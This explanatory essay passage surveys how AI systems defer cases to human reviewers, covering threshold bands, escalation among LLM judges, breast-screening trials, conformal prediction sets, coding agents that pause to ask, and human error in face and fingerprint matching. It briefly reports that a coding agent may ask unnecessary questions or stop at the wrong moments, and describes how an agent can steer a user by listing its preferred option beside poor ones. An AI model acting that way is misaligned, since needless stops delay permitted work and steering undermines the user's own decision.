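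With unequal harms, it should start at the cost tie instead. In both situations, a shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher fee. The organisation raises the minimum benefit that a review must offer until its staff can handle all the deferred cases. This table gives the resulting bands for a perfect reviewer.

| Minimum benefit of a review | Band if both errors cost 1 | Band if a missed disease costs 20 and a needless recall 1 |
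|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10–90% | 0.5–90% |
| 0.3 | 30–70% | 1.5–70% |
| 0.5 | 50% only | 2.5–50% |
| 0.8 | None | 4–20% |

When the harms are unequal, the upper threshold moves much further than the lower one. If a programme lost half its radiologists and trimmed the same number of points from each end of the band, it would therefore drop the wrong scans from human review.

Muric and Minton also show that the band depends on what the organisation wants to maximise. The F1 score, a common measure, combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the system flags. The best single threshold for F1 is half the highest F1 score the system can achieve, so it is never above 50%. The cases most useful to review need not be centred on 50% either.

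The same paper simulated 10,000 cases in which most scores were near 0 or 1. Reviewing 20% of them gave an F1 score of about 0.93 at best, and further reviews helped less and less. With the company's own software for matching duplicate records, sending fewer than 3% of pairs to a person was enough for an F1 score above 0.985, because the software was extremely confident about nearly all of them. But Muric and Minton had no correct answers for those pairs. They calculated the score by assuming that the software's probabilities were calibrated and that reviewers never made mistakes, so an overconfident system would have produced an equally high score.

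The band and the number of reviews also can't both stay fixed when the number of cases varies from day to day. A fixed band makes the queue grow on busy days, while a fixed number of reviews means that a case that would have gone to a person on Monday may get an automatic decision on Tuesday. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* raises the penalty for deferring a case as the queue gets longer, which is efficient but makes the treatment of one applicant depend on how many others applied. An organisation that owes people equal treatment may prefer to keep the band fixed and hire extra staff for busy days.

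### When confidence is a safe guide to ranking

Sending the AI's least confident cases to a person is meant to raise accuracy on the rest, but it can lower it. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, sets out when it works for systems that rank things, such as films, adverts or patients waiting for care. Raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if, and only if, the cases in any band of confidence are no more accurate on average than the cases above that band. A team can look for bands that break this condition, which Doku calls inversion zones, by grouping past cases by confidence and comparing the groups' accuracy.

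Whether the condition holds depends on why the system is uncertain. Doku tested a film recommender on a public set of ratings, using the number of ratings behind each prediction to measure confidence. When the test users were new to the system, predictions based on little data were worse, and dropping the least confident quarter of predictions steadily reduced the typical error from 1.057 stars to 1.012.

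When Doku trained the recommender on older ratings and tested it on later ones, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% increased it to 1.035. A user with hundreds of old ratings looks like a safe case even if their taste has changed and those ratings no longer help. Dropping the predictions on which five retrained models disagreed most worked much better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small reversal along the way.

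An inversion can also come from a poor confidence score. In data on people who had clicked on adverts, a score with hand-set weights produced a low-confidence group that bought more often than the medium-confidence group (9.3% against 6.9%). A simple trained model using the same information ordered the groups correctly.

A system can meet the condition and still not be useful. In Doku's medical test, software assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, and its accuracy rose every time the threshold did. It was right in 35% of all cases and in 93% of the 3% about which it was most confident. People would have to handle the other 97%, and the theorem does not cover whether they would do better than the software.

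Doku's condition also concerns confidence in individual predictions, so when an employer has ten interview places, meeting the condition does not establish whether the tenth-ranked applicant belongs above the eleventh.

### Judges that pass comparisons on

Language models that judge other models' answers can use the same approach. A cheaper judge decides the comparisons it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Some designs measure confidence by having the judge imitate several human annotators and checking how often the imitated annotators agree.

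*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search for factual questions. If the judge is uncertain, it searches for evidence, and it flags the case for a person only if it is still uncertain. Searching first makes sense when the difficulty is a missing fact, because a search costs much less than a reviewer. It would help little when two answers differ only in style.

#### What the guarantees promise

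Several of these systems come with a statistical guarantee, for example that people will agree with at least 85% of the verdicts the system accepts. To provide one, developers collect comparisons that people have already judged and measure how often the judge disagrees with them at various confidence thresholds. A threshold passes only if the disagreement rate, after allowing for chance, stays within the 15% limit. If people disagreed with 20 of 200 accepted verdicts, the developers can be 95% sure that the true rate is below about 14%, so the threshold passes. If they disagreed with 4 of 40, the observed rate is the same 10%, but the smaller sample means the true rate could be as high as 21%, so the threshold fails.

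This extra step makes a large difference. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) compared such methods with a simple rule that accepted every GPT-4 verdict with a stated confidence above 85%. On two of the four datasets, the simple rule did not reach 85% agreement with people in any run. The method that most often reached 85% agreement used a separate model trained to estimate confidence, and passed comparisons up a chain of three judges.

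The guarantee depends on new comparisons resembling the ones that people judged. A team that calibrates its judge on chat answers has no guarantee for code. The usual method also assumes that disagreement with people falls as the judge's confidence rises. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), this assumption fails as the number of candidate answers grows. The paper's method restores it by splitting the judgment into stages and calibrating each one. Weaker models can still pass hard cases to stronger ones.

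The guarantee also measures agreement with people, not correctness, and it is an average over all accepted verdicts. A judge could meet an 85% target by being nearly perfect on obvious comparisons and poor on close calls. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, graduate students gave conflicting results on a third of the hard pairs, so no judge could reach 85% agreement with individual students on pairs like those. A well-calibrated system would send most of them to a person, who would have no more consensus to rely on than the judge did.

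#### Errors that escalation does not catch

A second judge helps only if the first one sends it the cases the first gets wrong and the second does not make the same errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a hosted judge called JEV that returns only a decision. It cites an earlier comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. A chain of JEV followed by those judges saved money but barely beat the best single judge.

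*JEV-as-a-Judge* passes JEV's uncertain cases to a stronger judge that reasons before it answers. This can improve those verdicts, but JEV's confident errors never reach the second judge, which would have missed most of them anyway. To find those errors, a team has to give people a random sample of the verdicts that the system accepted.

### Breast screening in practice

Breast screening provides the best evidence from real use, because the studies are very large and follow-up eventually shows which women had cancer. Its designs go back to *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a retrospective study of "decision referral". The software cleared scans it classified as normal with high confidence and referred all the others to a radiologist, with a warning about any it classified as clearly suspicious.

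#### The German study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a version of this at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. They analysed the scans of 461,818 women. The software came from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. It tagged 57% of scans as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, and left the rest untagged.

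Two radiologists read every scan, as usual in Germany, so no woman got an automatic decision. Each radiologist chose whether to use the software. If a radiologist using it judged a scan to be normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area. The radiologist could then keep or change the verdict.

When at least one radiologist used the software, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

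These figures include a large statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the software to read the scans tagged as normal and then switched to another program for the rest, so the two groups of women were not comparable. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and recalls were more common with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method in several ways, including a test with a sham intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. Even so, the result depends more on the statistical model than it would in a randomised trial.

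The extra cancers came from scans where the software was confident and the radiologist had overlooked something, not from close calls. The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their verdict on 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

The tags did change how radiologists spent their time. The median reading took 16 seconds for a scan tagged as normal, 30 seconds for one without a tag and 99 seconds for one that triggered the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if the software had cleared the scans it tagged as normal without a radiologist reading them, radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Compared with screening without the software, recalls would have been 15% lower and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. The programme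 would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among those scans in the software group.

#### The Swedish trial

Researchers in Sweden avoided self-selection by assigning women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. In one group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores. About 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

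The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper bound was below the preset limit of 1.20, so the trial showed that the AI arrangement was not unacceptably worse, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

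Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews the trial's three main analyses and notes that the workload for radiologists fell by 44%. None of the analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that the trial took place in one country with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also tested the risk sorting and the marks on the images together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

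CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* reports that a larger trial, with nearly 700,000 women, began in November 2026 to test whether one specialist could read most scans instead of two. An earlier English study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, suggests that the thresholds will need attention. Researchers ran Google's software alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without letting it affect any woman's care, and the scores differed enough from those in past data that the thresholds needed recalibrating.

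#### Sorting by risk is not the same as finding ties

The German and Swedish systems both sort scans by risk, not by how close the decision is. A Swedish scan with a score of 10 may show an obvious tumour, or it may be a case where recalling the patient and not recalling her are almost equally good options. It gets two readers either way. The German scans without a tag are similarly mixed. These studies are good evidence for giving risky scans more human attention, but they do not measure how much a radiologist adds when the decision is close.

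A Dutch study came closer to testing that. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues applied a different rule to 41,469 past scans. Their software estimated both the probability of cancer and its own uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the score for the most suspicious area. The software decided whether to recall the patient when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists decided the other cases.

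The software would have decided 38% of the scans alone, with almost no change in recalls or detected cancers. It was also better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when it was certain (AUROC 0.96) than when it was not (0.87), so its certainty indicated to some extent which cases were difficult for it. But no radiologist would have seen the scans of 19% of the recalled women, which Verboom thinks patients may not accept.

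Even this rule is based on uncertainty about the diagnosis, so none of these three studies identified the scans where recall and no recall were nearly equal options.

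## Showing a person the remaining options instead of a verdict

Decision-support software usually shows the reviewer a single recommendation and leaves them to work out when to trust it. It can instead remove the options it can rule out and show the rest. For the patient whose diagnoses had probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%, the screen would list the first two and let the reviewer choose.

A list like this is a *prediction set* if it contains every option that the system cannot rule out at a stated error rate. The set is short when the system's confidence is high and longer when it is low, so its length also shows the reviewer how hard the case was for the system. A list that always gave the top three options would not show this, because it would be the same length for every case.

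### Building a set by the conformal method

The usual way to build prediction sets is conformal prediction. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). It works with any model without retraining, but it requires some past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Suppose a clinic wants sets that contain the right diagnosis for 80% of patients.

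1. The clinic takes nine past patients and looks up the probability that the model gave to each one's correct diagnosis. These are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
2. It subtracts each probability from 100%, which gives scores of 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 70 and 90. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
3. It multiplies the target by the number of patients plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the eighth-smallest score, 70, becomes the cut-off.
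4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score 70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

| Probabilities for a new patient | Prediction set |
|---|---|
| 90%, 6%, 4% | First diagnosis |
| 50%, 48%, 2% | First and second diagnoses |
| 50%, then five at 10% each | First diagnosis |
| 28%, 27%, 25%, 20% | Empty |

The method works because a new patient who resembles the old ones is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. The correct diagnosis misses the cut-off only if its score ranks ninth or tenth from the lowest, which happens two times in ten. For a target of 95%, the clinic would need at least 19 past patients. With only nine, step 3 would require a tenth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the clinic would have to list every diagnosis for every patient.

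### What the guarantee covers

The 80% is an average over patients. The third patient in the table gets a single diagnosis, which looks confident, but if the model is calibrated, that diagnosis is wrong half the time. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that no method can guarantee the stated rate for each case without further assumptions about the data. As with the guarantees for language-model judges, the average can be good even when results on close calls are poor.

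*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that can list one, both or neither of two possible answers. A list of both always includes the right answer, so errors occur only when the system lists one answer, which may be wrong, or none, which always counts as an error. Suppose a system has a 5% error rate on 1,000 cases, lists both answers for 500 of them and never returns an empty list. All 50 errors are then among the 500 single answers. A company that acted automatically on single answers and deferred the rest would have a 10% error rate on its automatic decisions.

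Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat a set with both answers as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. That reading can be wrong with the clinic's method. The last patient in the table gets an empty set, although the case could be an ordinary close call between four diagnoses. The faulty sensor that led a model to output a probability of 99.995% would produce a single answer rather than an empty set.

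The guarantee is also an average over the different past patients the clinic might have picked. With nine past patients, there is about a 7% chance that the resulting cut-off covers fewer than 60% of future patients. With 999, coverage will almost always be between 77% and 83%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the usual guarantee, which holds for any number of past cases, may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few. The guarantee also depends on future patients resembling past ones. If the clinic starts treating children or a new infection arrives, the cut-off may be wrong, and the sets may not show it.

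The clinic's method doesn't account for how much harm each error does. It would list only "healthy" for the breast scan with a 4.8% probability of disease, where recall and no recall are tied. Designers can set a separate target for each diagnosis, but the resulting sets may be too long to be useful. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) did this for three possibilities: Parkinson's disease, a related group of disorders, and healthy. One policy included the recorded diagnosis about 99% of the time, but listed an average of 2.3 of the three possibilities. In one test, another policy put Parkinson's disease in every set, so it included every patient with the disease but couldn't rule it out for anyone. A third listed only "healthy" for 24 people with a recorded disease.

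A set can also include options that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably contained the right class but often included unlikely ones too.

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed making experts choose from a conformal set so that they would not have to judge when to trust the software, but tested the idea only in simulations. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then tested it with 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023). Participants sorted photographs into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the software was right 84.8% of the time. A strict version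 of the system required participants to pick an answer from the set, while a lenient version also let them choose "Other" and give a different answer. The strict version produced more right answers at every error rate worth using.

"Other" can help only in the few cases where the list omits the right answer and a strict system would guarantee a mistake. In all the rest, it lets people abandon a list that contains the right answer. The participants also had only the photograph to go on. But a reviewer who can telephone a referee or order a biopsy may learn that every option on the list is wrong, and a strict system would prevent them from acting on that.

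Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether varying the length of the list helps. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, recognising emotions in Reddit comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. A third of the participants had no help and a third saw the model's top three answers. The rest saw conformal sets designed to contain the right answer as often as the top-three lists did. On all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists, but they weren't consistently faster.

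The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which amounts to a verdict. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers lengthened the sets for the emotion task from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Accuracy at each set length stayed about the same, but fewer sets had only one label. This makes the trial weaker evidence for showing sets in close calls, where a set has at least two options. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so participants would have done better by copying it, had they known which label it was. On the object task, people beat the model even without help.

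*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from a large online experiment. For easy images, people who saw prediction sets did no better, and sometimes did worse, than people who saw the model's top answer or a fixed list. Prediction sets had some advantage for images unlike the model's training data, especially when the sets were short.

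Sets can also help more with some groups of cases than with others. In the experiment by Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 600 people each did one of three tasks, one of which was to identify the occupation of a person in a photograph. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for photographs of older people. The gap widened when the researchers tried sets that contained the right answer about equally often for every age group, a common standard of fairness for prediction sets. The odds then rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people, although neither figure for older people was statistically significant. Older people's occupations were harder for the model to identify, so their sets had to be longer to contain the right answer as often, and people do worse with longer sets. Cresswell and colleagues recommend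 making the sets equally long for each group instead.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of these sets to human decision-makers remains unclear, because the guarantee is not clearly connected to people's goals or how they use a set. They compare sets with calibrated probabilities, which contain information that a set leaves out. With the clinic's cut-off of 30%, a patient whose top two options have probabilities of 50% and 48% gets the same two-item list as a patient whose options are at 65% and 33%. From the list alone, a reviewer cannot tell which case is closer or compare the expected costs of two treatments.

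The most relevant experiment for close calls used the margin, without a conformal guarantee. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a wildfire-fighting game. Each turn, the player chose one burning square on a map to extinguish. An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only squares whose scores were within a set distance of the best score (with a little randomness added). A distance of 0 left only the top-scoring square, and a distance of 1 left every burning square.

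At the best setting, a distance of about 0.1, players did about 30% better than people playing without restrictions and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Once the AI had removed the clearly worse moves, people improved on its choices only slightly, as one would expect from Fredkin's paradox when options are similar in value. Straitouri and colleagues had to find the best distance by experiment, and they caution that they tested only one toy game.

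The participants in these experiments had to choose immediately, but clinicians often don't. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of advanced lung cancer, interprets an ambiguous set as a sign that the measurements are not enough to tell whether a patient will respond to treatment. It recommends closer monitoring or further tests, and advises against changing the patient's care based on the set alone.

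### Robots and software agents that ask

A robot can use prediction sets to decide when to ask for help. In KnowNo, a system that researchers from Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, a language model proposes several next actions and conformal prediction removes the implausible ones. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person. For example, if someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, picking up either bowl may stay on the list. KnowNo also adds "an option not listed here" to the choices, in case the language model has not proposed the right action.

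Long tasks need a stricter target for each choice. If a robot makes ten choices, and each list of options independently has a 90% chance of containing the right action, the chance that all ten lists do is only 35%. Raising that to 90% requires about a 99% chance for each list, which makes the lists longer and the questions more frequent.

Programming agents often offer their users a choice, without any such guarantee. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that offering a choice was the most common reason the agent stopped work by itself (35% of stops). The agent also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

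The reasons come from a sample of 500,000 completed turns in interactive sessions. Claude itself worked out why the agent had stopped and grouped similar reasons. Anthropic's researchers then combined and renamed some of the groups, but privacy rules prevented them from reading the sessions to check the classification. The data cover one product in late 2025 and early 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

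The 35% may also include cases where the agent offered two approaches even though one was plainly better. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

### Asking about one factor

A reviewer with a list of options still has to settle the whole case. The system could instead ask the reviewer about the part it cannot judge. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for decisions that depend on several separate factors, and tests it on peer review of papers submitted to a conference. An AI model scores each paper on ten factors, such as originality and clarity, and a rule chooses which factors to ask a person about.

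In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about a factor depends on how much human judgments of it vary in ways that the AI's scores do not predict, and on how strongly that unpredicted part affects the outcome. The value is the variance of the unpredicted part multiplied by the square of its effect. For a selection panel that was considering one question at a time, the numbers might look like this:

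| Factor | Effect on the overall score, per point | Standard deviation of the unpredicted part | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | 0.6 | 0.5 points | 0.09 |
| Management | 0.4 | 2 points | 0.64 |
| Layout of the CV | 0.05 | 3 points | 0.02 |

The software should ask about management, even though technical skill matters more and the panel's opinion of the layout is harder to predict. A large gap between the AI's scores and the human ones is not in itself a reason to ask, because if the AI marks every candidate two points too high, a formula can subtract the two points. But no formula can recover the differences between candidates when the AI gives them all nearly the same mark.

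Tan and colleagues predicted the average reviewer score using data from up to 3,408 papers. With human judgments of only three of the ten factors, their average error was within 0.013 of the error with all ten. Rules that picked the most important factors, or those on which the AI and people disagreed most, did substantially worse. However, the researchers used a language model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews instead of questioning reviewers, so the results are probably better than real questioning would achieve. Their rule also chose the same factors for every paper, so a fixed questionnaire would have worked just as well here.

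Showing people the AI's prediction for each factor does not protect them from its mistakes. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested advice from models that first predict factors and then base a verdict on them. Every form of AI support in the study was much more useful when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong.

Questions about factors also work better when a judgment is missing than when values conflict. The panel torn between a programmer and a manager may fully agree on how well each manages people but disagree on how much management should count. The software should then ask about that weight instead.

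### Too many questions, and questions that steer

An agent can avoid many questions by working out which ones it can answer itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* distinguishes information an agent can look up from preferences that only the user can state. To teach Claude the difference, Anthropic trains it in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

Users sometimes ignore repeated prompts, so Claude Code also has a Plan Mode that shows the whole plan at the start for the user to edit and approve. This reduces interruptions, but users have to make some choices when they know least. Two database designs may look equally good in a plan, while a speed test halfway through would show that one is far better. Users can still step in later, but only if they notice the result.

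The way an agent presents a choice also affects the answer, especially in close calls, where a slight push can change the decision. Which options the agent lists probably has the largest effect. In the first trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants were free to ignore the conformal set, but chose from it 92–99% of the time, depending on the task. These rates almost exactly matched the stated chance that the set contained the right answer. An option left off the list is therefore unlikely to be chosen, and an agent that lists the design it prefers beside two poor ones has in effect made the decision itself. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reverses the usual procedure: the person proposes a set of options first and the software then helps to refine it, so the person can name an option that the software would have left out.

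The order of the options may also affect which one people choose. Cresswell and colleagues did not show participants the model's ranking or probabilities, but some option still has to come first on the screen. To measure this effect, a company can shuffle the options and record what people choose. If users pick the first of two shuffled options 70% of the time, its position determines many of their choices.

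The wording of an AI's explanation can make people defer to the AI too much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the participants who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar when the AI added a neutral explanation, but lower when the explanation was designed to persuade. An agent that offers two approaches should therefore describe both in the same neutral format, include the main drawback of each, and state any preference separately.

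## How well people judge the cases a machine could not settle

A neutral description of two options is useful only to a reviewer who can tell which is better. Reviewers need some skill or evidence that the machine lacked, and enough independence to act on it when the machine suggests the other option, but they often lack one or the other.

### Picking a face from a list of look-alikes

Face searches directly test what a reviewer can see, because every case has a right answer and the software has already removed the faces that are easy to rule out. When someone applies for an Australian passport, software compares the new photograph with those of existing passport holders and shows an officer the closest matches. If the applicant appears among them under another name, the application may be fraudulent.

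White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on this job in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Using real passport photographs, they had the software find the eight most similar faces in a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, they replaced the weakest match with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

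| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Since half of the lists contained no match, anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The officers scored slightly lower, although that strategy would never catch a fraud. More experienced staff were no more accurate, but individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. An earlier paper, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), found much the same in a simpler task. Officers who compared photo cards with the people carrying them wrongly accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos, and in a second test they did no better than students.

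Ageing explains some of the errors in the 2015 test, because the two photographs of an adult applicant were typically almost ten years apart. But people also made many mistakes when the applicant was not on the list, which ageing cannot explain. White and colleagues suggest that the software had made the task harder by finding such good look-alikes. Participants also did slightly worse on white faces than on others. Most Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have had more white faces to search for a close match, though White and colleagues are not sure this is the reason.

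If look-alikes are hard for reviewers to tell apart, improving the search by enlarging the database can make the reviewer's job harder. A bigger database is more likely to contain the right person, but also more likely to contain a stranger who looks almost the same. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* gives the same warning about fingerprint databases, some of which hold tens of millions of prints.

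The specialist examiners overlooked the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they were much less likely to pick the wrong person. Nobody knows whether this came from training, talent or working alongside other specialists, and there were only seven of them. Examiners may also do worse in real searches than in the test, because people tend to miss things they rarely see, and by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent.

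### When people and machines find the same cases hard

Suppose a machine and a reviewer each judge 1,000 pairs of faces as "same person" or "different people", and each gets 100 wrong. How accurate they could be together depends on whether they get the same pairs wrong.

| | Errors are unrelated | Both struggle with the same pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Only the machine wrong | 90 | 40 |
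| Only the reviewer wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Most they could get right together | 990 | 940 |

Reaching these totals would require knowing whether the machine or the reviewer was right every time they disagreed. In both columns the reviewer is right in exactly half of the disagreements, so always siding with the reviewer would leave the score at 900. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* states that a successful team needs a person who corrects the machine's errors and defers to the machine when the error is their own. It describes the performance of human-machine teams in face matching as "far from ideal".

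Deferral makes a shared weakness more harmful because the reviewer gets only the cases that are hard for the system. A hospital might find that its radiologists are excellent on ordinary scans, then give them only scans on which they are mediocre. The formula for a noisy reviewer is correct here only if the error rate is measured on the deferred cases.

Face recognition offers little hope that people will do well where machines do badly. In *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2023), 87 people and a neural network judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs showed identical twins, who are about as hard to tell apart as any two people can be, and the network outperformed the human participants.

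*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports two face-matching experiments in which participants had help from a simulated recognition system. People who trusted automation more gained more from the help, but the average participant still did worse than the system would have done alone. A relatively skilled subgroup did better with the system than either the subgroup or the system could alone. Choosing skilled reviewers may therefore matter more than changing how much reviewers trust the machine.

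### Fingerprints and the Mayfield case

Fingerprint examiners, who are trained specialists, rarely declare a false match. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* cites a large study in which they did so 0.1% of the time and wrongly ruled out a true match 7.5% of the time. Those rates describe their work in general, but their closest calls tend to come from poor-quality marks and from automated fingerprint identification systems (AFIS), which search a database and return a ranked list of candidates.

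Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested 23 examiners on 160 marks of medium or low quality. The examiners believed they were doing ordinary casework. Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints, and the researchers put the true match in about half of the lists, sometimes at the top and sometimes further down. The examiners had to compare each mark with every candidate on its list, which made 55,200 comparisons.

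Examiners missed 27% of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. Moving the match down the list did not raise this figure overall, but examiners spent longer on a match at the top, and when they worked quickly, its position affected how often they missed it. The software's numerical scores had little effect.

False identifications were rare, but they clustered at the top of the lists. There were 49, and as many as 37 may have been slips with the mouse. On the longer lists, examiners made four false identifications when the true match was also present, and in all four the true match was lower down than the print they chose. Prints near the top also tend to resemble the mark most, so position may not fully explain the clustering. The experiment probably understates the danger from look-alikes, because its database held the prints of only about 3,000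 people.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2006) describes how the FBI misidentified a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. The FBI searched for the print's source in a database that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. On 19 March it identified the print as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and on 6 May it arrested him. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before his release, and the FBI apologised to him and his family.

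Four experienced examiners had made the same mistake. The inquiry's chapter *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that up to 10 details in the Madrid print were consistent in position with the fingers of both men. The fourth examiner, whom the court had appointed to check the FBI's work, had never seen or read of two people's prints sharing even eight such details. But a search of 47 million people looks for exactly this kind of coincidence. A member of an international panel that reviewed the case recalled 25 to 30 false identifications from his 14 years on a board that investigated examiners' errors. All but one came from computer searches. It's hard to say how much riskier these searches were without knowing what share of all identifications came from them.

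Even so, the examiners could have avoided the error. The upper left part of the Madrid print plainly did not fit Mayfield's finger, and they explained the difference away by supposing that someone had touched the bag twice. The first examiner had also started to use Mayfield's clear print to interpret the blurred one from Madrid. Of the 15 matching details he listed, five do not exist on Daoud's finger, and there is no evidence that he had noticed any of those five in the Madrid print before seeing Mayfield's.

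Some members of the international panel blamed the error on faith in the search software. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General disagreed, because Mayfield was only the fourth-ranked of 20 candidates and the same examiner had searched for the source of at least seven other prints without declaring a match. People seem to have influenced one another more than the software influenced them. The unit chief admitted that his high regard for the first two examiners had biased his review. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match, and two days later the FBI repeated that it was "absolutely confident", without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed.

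The laboratory's rules made it harder for examiners to admit that a case was close. An examiner who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect would usually declare the crime-scene print to be of "no value", so investigators learned nothing about that suspect. The inspector general's consultants agreed that fear of letting a terrorist go could push an examiner towards a false match in such a case. The inspector general recommended using "inconclusive" more widely, so that investigators would know the suspect remained a possibility and could look for other evidence.

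### Seeing the machine's answer first

In the Mayfield case, the Spanish examiners did see the difference and reached a different answer from the same print. To find out how a machine's verdict affects what a reviewer sees, researchers have to keep the evidence the same and change only the verdict.

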